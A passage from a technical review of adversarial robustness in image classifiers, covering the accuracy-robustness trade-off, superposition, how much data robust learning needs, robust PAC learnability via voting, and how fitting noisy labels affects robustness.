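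Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods, partly because robust models generalise poorly. They tested this by adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. The robust models in the table used TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output within distance ε of each training image.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, without and with dropout | Accuracy under attack, without and with dropout |
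|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.85%, 96.66% | 2.66%, 1.52% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.83%, 93.46% | 58.12%, 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81%, 93.87% | 0.00%, 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.46%, 84.69% | 48.58%, 52.32% |

Dropout improved both clean accuracy and robustness in the TRADES models, so they had not reached a point where improving one required worsening the other. Their clean accuracy was still below that of ordinary networks, by about nine points on CIFAR-10. With dropout, the ordinary SVHN network generalised better but was slightly less robust. Dropout therefore helped robustness only when the training objective already included robustness.

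The loss of clean accuracy persists in recent work, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that some of it is avoidable. They identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but could misclassify after a perturbation of a tenth of the usual ε. Reducing the perturbations on these images during adversarial training hardly affected final robustness and could improve clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Perturbing every image equally therefore loses some accuracy without making the network more robust. Their training method improved the balance between accuracy and robustness compared with earlier methods, but this doesn't show that the trade-off can be removed entirely.

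### Robust networks that training does not find

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that standard training produces a fragile network on data for which an accurate, robust one exists. The inputs come from k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a single label and a centre mⱼ at distance √d from the origin, and the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. Within a cluster, the inputs vary around the centre with standard deviation at most 1 in each coordinate.

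A robust network for these data needs one hidden unit per cluster:

N(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · max(0, 4mⱼ·x/d − 2).

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's unit has value 2, and the other units stay at zero because their inputs are large and negative. Only the active unit affects the output near that point. Its slope is 4/√d, so the score keeps its sign within a distance of √d/2.

A linear classifier can also label the clusters correctly, using the sign of

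(1/d) Σⱼ yⱼmⱼ·x.

If the centres are exactly perpendicular, this network's score is +1 or −1 at each centre, as required. But the score changes with movement along all k centres at once, so its slope is √(k/d) and the nearest point with a different label is only √(d/k) from each centre. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, that distance is 10, compared with at least 50 for the robust network.

Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks share the linear classifier's weakness. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Earlier theorists had shown that once the average training loss falls below 1/n, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order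 conditions for a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This preference for some solutions over others, which the loss does not require, is called implicit bias. Frei and colleagues showed that with at least k(ln d)² training examples, any network meeting these conditions has low test error with high probability, however many hidden units it has. But if each label has a substantial share of the clusters, a perturbation with length of order √(d/k) changes the network's output label on almost every input. The perturbation adds or subtracts a multiple of Σⱼ yⱼmⱼ, depending on the input's label. This vector depends only on the data distribution, so the same one works on nearly all inputs and on every network that meets the conditions.

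The weight penalty in this problem may be the reason, since small weights favour combining the clusters. The linear classifier can be built from two ReLU units, one for each label. For d = 10,000, k = 100, perpendicular centres and equal numbers of each label, this network meets the constraints at the centres with ½‖θ‖² ≈ 0.14. The robust network, rescaled to meet the same constraints, has ½‖θ‖² ≈ 100, mostly because each of its 100 units needs a threshold to keep it inactive on other clusters. This comparison is only an illustration, since gradient flow need not reach the smallest possible weights, but the proof also shows that trained units combine inputs from many clusters in similar proportions.

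When the clusters are tight, the same training set can produce an accurate and robust classifier if each input is given the label of its nearest training example. The fragility is therefore not caused by a lack of information in the data, and the theorem isolates the effect of the training method more clearly than experiments on photographs can. Its assumptions are restrictive, though. For perpendicular centres and d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, they allow at most nine clusters if the standard deviation in each coordinate is 0.018, and more only if the clusters are even tighter. With a standard deviation of 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions.

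Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had proved a similar result in 2022 for training examples that are themselves nearly perpendicular to one another. Their result covered only perturbations of the training examples, and it could apply only when there were fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues extended it to test inputs and much larger training sets, and their theorem includes the earlier one as the case in which each cluster shrinks to a point.

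Implicit bias can also favour robustness. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the smallest w that satisfies yᵢw·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example also gives the largest ℓ2 input margin, 1/‖w‖. On separable data, gradient descent therefore converges to the most robust linear classifier of this form. The benefit depends on the model, because small weights in a network with hidden units do not ensure a large input margin. It also depends on training choices such as batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using averages over each batch. Haldar et al. found that batch normalisation suppressed the robustness gained from fuller convergence. They connect this with its tendency to give all examples similar margins instead of maximising the smallest one.

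### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that fragility comes from how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if few are active at once. The features' directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature slightly activates others that overlap with it, but the network can use thresholds to suppress this interference as long as it stays small.

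An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 400 others, each of which adds a tenth of its activation to it. Changing all 400 by 0.05 in random directions typically shifts the feature by about 0.1. Choosing the signs so that all the contributions point the same way shifts it by 2, although the perturbation has the same length. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little of this effect, as with flat decision boundaries in many dimensions.

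Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are sparser, meaning that each is zero more often. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The attacks increased reconstruction error more in networks with more superposition. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

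In the reverse experiment, training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features stored per hidden unit. Average interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Some robust networks were more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number.

These results show a causal link in the small networks, although changing sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with sparse features look more robust, but they found the opposite. A larger limitation is that the networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the experiments cannot show how superposition affects the relationship between test error and robust error.

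The researchers examined ResNet18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. Images attacked with a one-step method activated only 128 in that stage, although this attack had a larger effect than PGD in the first layer.

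Less superposition could explain the better reconstruction, but so could a loss of features. A robust network may have discarded the faint features that an attacker could reverse, leaving less for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Removing those features could then be what made the network robust, with less interference as a side effect. Separating the two explanations would require changing superposition in a real classifier without changing its features, and Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this.

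Another experiment fits both accounts. Ilyas and others showed in 2019 that a network can learn to classify clean images from a training set in which every image has a wrong label and a small adversarial perturbation towards that label. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the real classes. In the Tsipras model, this information consists of faint but predictive features, while Gorton and Lewis suggest the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features.

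The two accounts differ on whether the trade-off can be avoided. If accurate prediction requires features that an attacker can reverse, as in the Tsipras model, no network can be both highly accurate and robust. If the fragility comes from interference between features, a network with enough units could in principle keep every feature and avoid the interference by giving each one its own direction.

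## How much data robust generalisation needs

A training set may contain enough information to find an accurate classifier but not a robust one, even when a robust one exists. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple setting in which one example is enough for low test error, but the number needed for robustness grows with the input dimension. Theorems from 2026 show that the need for extra examples disappears if we instead compare the two tasks on their hardest distributions.

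### Two Gaussian classes

In the first of their two models, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·m + Gaussian noise.

The vector m has length √d, so its coordinates are around 1 in size, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know m. It multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. The test error is then

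Err = Φ(−w·m / (σ‖w‖₂)).

The weight vector w equals m plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. With a single example, this noise can be several times larger than m. But it points in a random direction, so it hardly affects w·m, which stays close to d. The test error is therefore low even for n = 1, as long as σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4).

An ℓ∞ attack shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct label by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so

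Rob = Φ(−(w·m − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)).

The noise in the weights cancels out in w·m but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values. A coordinate with a badly estimated weight contributes little to accuracy, but the attacker can exploit its full weight. The table gives typical values for d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, when every coordinate of m is +1 or −1.

| Training examples | Test error | Sum of absolute weights | Robust error |
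|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 48,500 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | below 10⁻⁸ | 22,900 | 80% |
| 10 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 17,200 | 14% |
| 20 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 13,500 | 0.07% |

A classifier that used m itself would have a weight sum of 10,000 and a robust error of practically zero. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and more data alone makes the classifier robust.

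The formula also shows how the number of examples needed, n, grows. When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n. The attack fails on a typical input only if ε‖w‖₁ is below w·m ≈ d, which requires n to be above about 0.64ε²σ². If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the required n grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that 64ε²√d examples bring the robust error down to 1% for ε up to 1/4, if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. For ε below 1/(4d^(1/4)), a single example is enough for robustness too.

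### Why no other algorithm does much better

Averaging is only one way to learn, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs almost as many examples. Suppose that the coordinates of m are independent standard normal variables. After n examples, the best estimate of m is

m̂ = n/(σ² + n) · (average of yᵢxᵢ).

Given the training data, a new positive example has a Gaussian distribution centred at m̂, and a new negative example has one of the same shape centred at −m̂. An attacker can subtract m̂ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than chance.

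The attacker can do this if no coordinate of m̂ exceeds ε. When n is much smaller than σ², the estimate shrinks strongly towards zero and its coordinates are small. The robust error, averaged over m, is therefore at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d).

With σ proportional to d^(1/4), this matches the averaging method's requirement up to constant and logarithmic factors. The attacker can compute the perturbation from the training data alone, so the same perturbation works against every algorithm. Shifting the class means by m̂ between training and testing has the same effect, even if no one perturbs individual inputs.

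The theorem describes how the required sample size grows with d better than it predicts actual sample sizes. With ε = 0.5 and the table's ratio of σ to d^(1/4), the explicit bound rules out learning from one example only once d reaches about 1.6 million. The bound also averages over all possible directions of m. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior knowledge about the real direction could need fewer examples, and that real image classes may be less noisy than the model assumes.

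### Binary features and thresholding

Their second model replaces the Gaussian noise with random sign flips. Each coordinate of m is now +1 or −1, and each coordinate of x equals the matching coordinate of y·m with probability 1/2 + a and has the opposite sign otherwise. If a is around d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a low test error.

Linear classifiers still need at least about √d/ln d examples to be robust when ε is around a. When ε is above 3a, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6, however much data the learner has. With d = 10,000 and a = 0.1, even the ideal weights w = m give the correct label an average score of 2ad = 2,000. The attacker can subtract εd from that score, so an ε of 0.2 is enough to defeat the classifier on a typical input.

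Replacing each coordinate by its sign before applying the weights removes the difficulty. The undisturbed coordinates are all +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can flip a sign, and taking signs restores the original input. The classifier learned from one example then has the same low error with and without an attack, for any ε below 1.

The two distributions are about equally easy for ordinary generalisation, but robust generalisation needs about √d examples on one and only one example on the other. The amount of data needed for ordinary generalisation therefore doesn't determine the amount needed for robustness. Needing only one example also depends on choosing a classifier that suits the data. Thresholding would not protect inputs whose coordinates are often near zero, as they are in the Gaussian model.

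### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether real images behave like either model by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each subset and attack radius, they reported the best accuracy over several training radii and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more examples under attack than on clean images. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough to show where accuracy stops improving. Clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

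They also tested thresholding by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. At an attack radius of 0.1, adding the filters to an ordinarily trained network gave nearly the best robustness then known. The original network could have learned the same filters, so fixing them helped by narrowing the choice of classifiers. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black or white.

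The MNIST result supports the theory better than the curves do. The curves show only how many examples adversarial training needed, while the Gaussian theorem applies to every possible algorithm. A better algorithm might need fewer examples, especially since adversarial training can lose robust test accuracy when it runs for too long.

### Inputs without labels

The extra examples do not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from the inequality

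Rob(f, ε) ≤ Err(f) + P[f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within ε of x].

This inequality is a looser form of the earlier split into test error and boundary error. Unlike boundary error, the second probability does not involve the true label, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled inputs. The inequality alone does not determine how many unlabelled inputs are enough.

Zhai and colleagues proved that a learner in the Gaussian model can reach a robust error of at most 1% with one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to d, for ε up to 1/2 and large enough d. The unlabelled inputs form two clouds centred at m and −m, so they vary most along the line between the centres. In the example with d = 10,000 and σ = 6, the variance is 10,036 along that line and 36 in every perpendicular direction. The learner finds the direction of greatest variance, which gives m up to its sign and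 length. It then uses the labelled example to determine which cloud is positive.

Another approach is self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and a robust classifier then learns from those labels. In the same example, the classifier learned from one labelled input is right 99.7% of the time. Averaging 20 inputs it has labelled should therefore work almost as well as averaging 20 correctly labelled ones, which gave a robust error of 0.07%. In this example, good ordinary generalisation helps to produce robustness by supplying the labels. Zhai and colleagues report that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained similar theoretical results in 2019 and used robust self-training to improve certified robustness on images.

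Zhai and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 by hiding most of the labels. They trained the network on attacked images, using the true labels where these were available and the network's own predictions for the rest. All attacks had an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labelled images | 60.57% | 30.54% |
| 5,000 labelled, the rest unlabelled | 60.46% | 33.54% |
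| 10,000 labelled images | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| 10,000 labelled, the rest unlabelled | 73.35% | 42.48% |
| The same, with one attack step in training instead of seven | 78.64% | 2.27% |
| 50,000 labelled images | 85.40% | 49.99% |

With 10,000 labels, adding the unlabelled images recovered 5 of the 12.5 points of robust accuracy lost by hiding the other labels, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. The gain may have been only partial because the network's own predictions were much less reliable than in the Gaussian example. Weakening the training attack improved generalisation to clean images by about five points but removed almost all the network's robustness.

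### When more data widens the difference between models

More data can also make a robust model perform worse on clean inputs relative to a standard one. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* compares a standard linear classifier with an adversarially trained one on Gaussian data. Its "gap" is the difference between their test losses on clean inputs. The loss is −y(w·x), and no weight may exceed W in absolute value.

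Each model weights each feature separately. Let u be the average of a feature over the training data after multiplying by the labels. The standard model gives the feature a weight of W with the sign of u. The robust model gives it a weight of zero unless |u| exceeds ε, because a weaker feature is not worth using under attack. The table shows the expected difference in test loss for a single feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, taking W = 1.

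| Training examples | Difference at ε = 0.5 | Difference at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With very little data, the standard model often gets the feature's sign wrong, so it gains little from using it. More data makes the standard model more reliable, which widens the difference. If ε is smaller than the feature's true mean, the robust model eventually recognises the feature as strong enough and the difference shrinks to zero. If ε is larger, the robust model becomes more and more certain to discard the feature, and the difference grows towards a permanent limit. (The paper puts this limit at 2, but a weight of zero gives 1.)

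The difference stops growing and starts shrinking at ever larger n as ε approaches the feature's mean from below. Growth over the available range of n is therefore not evidence that the growth will continue. The analysis also uses a loss that keeps falling as scores rise on examples already classified correctly, so it does not directly predict the difference in error rates.

### Complexity of the worst-case loss

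A more general approach is to bound the robust generalisation gap for every classifier in a class at once, using Rademacher complexity. For a linear classifier, the worst-case score of the correct label is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The Rademacher complexity of these scores is

(1/n) E[sup over w of (w·Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢxᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ Σᵢ ξᵢ)],

where the ξᵢ are the coin flips from the original definition. If the class contains −w whenever it contains w, this is never smaller than the ordinary complexity. Reversing every coin flip and the sign of w leaves the first term unchanged but reverses the second. When we average over the two cases, the second term cancels for any fixed w, and choosing the best w separately in each case can only increase the result. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* credits this result, and the finding that the robust version depends on dimension, to Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett.

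The sum of n coin flips is typically about √n in size, and it raises the supremum only when it is negative. The increase in complexity is therefore at most

ε · (largest ‖w‖₁ in the class) / (2√n).

If the class limits the ordinary length ‖w‖₂ to 1, the increase can reach ε√d/(2√n), because ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d. Limiting ‖w‖₁ to 1 instead keeps the increase to at most ε/(2√n) in any dimension. Penalising ‖w‖₁, the sum of absolute weights, is therefore a natural way to control the robust gap under ℓ∞ attacks.

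However, these bounds do not explain the Gaussian result. With ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary complexity is about 6√(d/n), and the attack adds at most 0.25√(d/n), or 4%. Yet the classifier needs one example for a low test error and more than ten for a low robust error. The bound does not reflect this difference because it greatly overestimates how many examples ordinary learning needs. Schmidt and colleagues make the same criticism of margin-based bounds, which would require a growing number of examples even where one is enough.

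Neural networks have no simple formula for the worst-case score. If every network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, an attack changes the score, and therefore raises the complexity, by at most εL. But the εL term does not shrink as n grows, so this bound cannot show that the robust gap tends to zero. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, and separately Khim and Loh, instead bounded specially constructed substitutes for the worst-case loss.

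### Robust learning for every distribution

A stricter test of a learning algorithm is whether it succeeds on every distribution. In this framework, known as PAC learning, we fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples guarantee an error of at most μ with probability 1 − q. Let V be the VC dimension of the class. If some classifier in the class is perfect, the best learner needs a number of examples proportional to

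(V + ln(1/q)) / μ.

For ordinary learning, choosing any classifier in the class that fits the training data comes within a logarithmic factor of this. The robust equivalent, which we can call robust fitting, is to choose a classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training data. It is an idealised form of adversarial training.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) show in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust fitting can fail completely. Their example uses 3k inputs, all positive, that are too far apart for their perturbation regions to overlap. For every choice of k of these inputs, the class contains a classifier that answers "positive" everywhere except at k points, one in the perturbation region of each chosen input. No two classifiers share an exception, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and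 the VC dimension is at most 1. Every classifier labels all 3k inputs correctly, but an attack can make it fail on its k chosen inputs by moving each one to the exception in its region.

Let the distribution be uniform over 2k of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. A learner with k examples sees at most half of these 2k inputs. It must return a classifier that fails near k of the 3k inputs, and each unseen input has at least a 50% chance of being among the 2k. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4, although its test error is zero. Combining these constructions for every k gives a single class, still with VC dimension at most 1, for which no number of examples is enough.

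This argument applies only to proper learners, which must return a member of the class. The rule "always positive" is robust on all 3k inputs but does not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that if the learner may return a classifier outside the class, every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever perturbations the attacker can use. Their bound on the number of training examples is proportional to V·V*/μ, up to logarithmic factors, where V* is the dual VC dimension, defined by exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers V* is about as large as V, but for some classes it is 2^(V+1) − 1, which makes the bound exponential in V.

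A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Only constant classifiers can then have a robust error below 1, so the learner only has to choose between "always positive" and "always negative". If one of them is perfectly robust, a single example is enough. On an infinite input space, the same class has infinite VC dimension, so ordinary learning is impossible.

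### Voting among robust classifiers

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the exponential factor. Its algorithm uses robust fitting to train each classifier within bagging, an old technique that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is proportional to (V + ln(1/q))/μ, as in ordinary learning.

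Voting helps because the attacker must find a single perturbed input that fools at least half of the classifiers, instead of searching for one classifier's weak point. In the example above, each private point fools only one classifier, so the vote fails there only if that classifier holds at least half of the votes.

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026), using a short counting proof. Their algorithm applies robust fitting to each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of the n training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors.

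To bound its errors, leave out each training example in turn and ask whether an attack on that example can fool the vote trained on the others. Let h be the number of examples for which it can. Each of these has a witness, a perturbed version that the vote gets wrong. The proof shows that h is at most 60V:

1. Half of all subsets omit a given example. If the vote among those subsets is wrong at the witness, at least half of them are wrong there, which is a quarter of all subsets.
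2. The average subset is therefore wrong at h/4 or more of the witnesses. Since no subset can be wrong at more than h, at least one subset in 16 is wrong at h/5 or more.
3. A subset that contains an example is never wrong at its witness, because robust fitting gets every perturbation of its training examples right. To be wrong at a particular set of h/5 witnesses, a subset must omit all the corresponding examples. At most a fraction 2^(−h/5) of subsets do so.
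4. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, classifiers from a class with VC dimension V can produce at most (eh/V)^V different patterns of errors on h witnesses, when h is at least V.

The subsets with many errors make up at least 1/16 of the total, but each pattern accounts for at most a fraction 2^(−h/5). Therefore

2^(h/5) ≤ 16 (eh/V)^V.

The left side grows exponentially in h and the right side only as a power of h, so the inequality fails once h exceeds 60V.

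A new example is statistically no different from one left out of the sample, so the expected robust error after n training examples is at most 60V/(n + 1). To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri take votes on initial segments of the data of different lengths, then take a majority of those votes. The proof does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbations, because it uses only one witness per example.

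Often no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, and the learner can only aim to come within μ of the best one. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a number of examples proportional to (V + ln(1/q))/μ² is enough when the learner uses a learned threshold instead of a simple majority. This number also matches the requirement for ordinary learning up to constants, while Montasser's bound for this case has extra logarithmic factors. Neither requirement can be improved in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker cannot change anything.

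Robust learning may still need more computation than ordinary learning. A vote over all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of about V* resamples is enough. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that relies on robust fitting must run it V* times. With fewer runs, its robust error can exceed 1/5, however many examples it has. Ordinary learning, by contrast, can reach its optimal rate with a vote among three classifiers.

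### Why the two results are compatible

The 2026 theorems show that robustness requires no extra data, while Schmidt and colleagues proved that it requires about √d times as much. The two results compare different pairs of numbers. Linear classifiers without a constant term have VC dimension d, so the theorems guarantee robust learning from a number of examples proportional to d, which ordinary learning also needs on its hardest distributions.

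| Setting | Examples for low test error | Examples for low robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes | 1 | about √d |
| Binary features, linear classifier | 1 | about √d |
| Binary features, thresholding classifier | 1 | 1 |
| Linear classifiers, hardest distribution | proportional to d | proportional to d |

Ordinary and robust learning both need far fewer examples on the Gaussian distribution than in the worst case, but the reduction is by a larger factor for ordinary learning. A requirement of √d examples is consistent with the general theorem, which guarantees only that d examples are enough. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine how much extra data robustness takes on a particular distribution, such as natural images.

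The guarantee also does not imply that an accurate classifier will be robust, since it applies only to a learner that robustly fits the training data many times and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

For modern networks the bound is also far too large to be informative. AlexNet can fit random labels on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its VC dimension is at least about 50,000, the number of training images. With V = n = 50,000, the bound 60V/(n + 1) is about 60. The algorithm may be more useful in practice than the bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would narrow the robust generalisation gap.

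## How overfitting and model size affect robustness

A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, including wrong ones. This interpolation often raises test error only slightly, in which case researchers call it benign overfitting. It can harm robustness more, because a small perturbation can move a nearby input to a point where the network has memorised a wrong label. A larger network can fit the same labels with a smoother function, but training does not necessarily find one.

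### Memorised label noise

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave conditions under which fitting wrong labels always destroys robustness. Suppose that N balls of radius ε/2 together contain a share c of all inputs, that each ball has probability at least c/N, and that the true label is constant within each ball. Each training label is wrong with probability ν. If

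n ≥ (N/(cν)) ln(N/q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that fits all n labels has a robust error of at least c.

To prove this, consider one ball. A training example lands in it and gets a wrong label with probability at least cν/N, so the chance that none of the n examples does so is at most exp(−cνn/N). For the n above, this is at most q/N. Summing over all the balls, the probability that any ball lacks a mislabelled training example is at most q, so with probability at least 1 − q every ball contains one. Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so every input in the balls is then within ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

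If 100 equally likely balls contain all the inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough for the robust error to be 100% with 95% confidence. The test error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled training points, and a new input almost never coincides with one of them.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset made by repeatedly adding Gaussian noise to two images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped a share of the 4,000 training labels. When the noise was weak, examples of the same class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels and its robust error stayed low. When the noise was stronger (σ = 1), the network could fit them, and for a range of flip rates its robust error jumped while its test error stayed close to zero. Most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples in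 the network's internal representation. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had learned only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones.

Adversarial training partly prevents this memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set. An adversarially trained network's predictions differed from the labels on 997 training examples, 994 of which had been given random labels. But several thousand labels were wrong, so this network had still memorised most of them.

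Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as an animal in a rare pose, because it treats them much like mislabelled ones. The network then misclassifies similar test images, which explains part of the drop in accuracy on clean images. With an ℓ2 training radius of 1, this accuracy fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on the training set and from 95.25% to 81.62% on the test set.

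### When wrong labels are too sparse to matter

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about dense, single-class balls. For any distribution on a bounded region, fitting the labels forces a robust error of at least 1/4 once

n ≥ (8N/ν) ln(2N/q),

where N is now the region's covering number for balls of radius ε/2. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, they estimated that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000.

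Images may occupy only a k-dimensional surface, in which case N would grow as (1/ε)ᵏ. Reducing the radius ε by a factor of four should then require about 4ᵏ times as many wrong labels to produce the same robust error. In a CIFAR-10 network, robust error reached 80% at one radius with 10% of labels flipped, and at a quarter of that radius with 70% flipped. That gives 4ᵏ = 7, or k ≈ 1.4, which is far too few dimensions for photographs.

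No better theorem is possible without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal proved that on a sphere of radius 1, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and still have a robust error close to zero for any ε below 1/4. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. The mislabelled points are so far apart that almost no new input lies near one, and the classifier can be wrong at those points alone. A high-dimensional classifier can therefore fit wrong labels and remain robust. Real networks become fragile because their errors extend well beyond the mislabelled points. Human labelling mistakes also reduced robustness less than random ones at the same rate.

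A similar limit applies to regression, where the label is a number. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) compares the lowest worst-case error achievable by methods that fit noisy labels exactly with the lowest achievable by any method. Exact fitting adds error that depends on the largest label noise among the training points within ε of a new input. If d is fixed and nεᵈ is small, this extra error is proportional to nεᵈ, which is roughly the chance that at least one training point is that close. Once nεᵈ exceeds a multiple of ln n, the extra error grows with n, so more data makes a method that fits the labels exactly less robust.

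They illustrated the harm by fitting the curve x³ − x to 80 points with label noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error when an attacker can move the input by up to ε.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | Error, ε = 0 | Error, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at training points | within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
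| Same, adjusted at training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Smallest-weight neural network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods have the same ordinary error because they differ only at the 80 training points. Under attack, the method that fits the labels most closely has three times the error of the method that ignores the requirement.

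Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. However, their theorem has little bearing on imperceptible changes to images. If inputs were spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional cube, a new input would almost never be within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 of any of 50,000 training points. That distance is about 13 times the usual attack radius.

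In high dimensions, the effect of overfitting on robustness depends on how a model fits the noise. Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that when the smallest-weight linear fit overfits benignly, it is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is robust. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) found in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible robust error when perturbations are moderate.

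### Interpolation without wrong labels

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) considers linear regression with more input dimensions than examples. The label is w*·x for an unknown w* of length 1, and the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables. The attacker may move x by up to ε in ℓ2 distance, but only at right angles to w*, so the correct label never changes.

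Let a be the error of the learned weights along w*, and b the length of their component at right angles to it. The ordinary squared error is a² + b², and the worst-case squared error is

a² + (1 + ε²)b² + εb√(8(a² + b²)/π).

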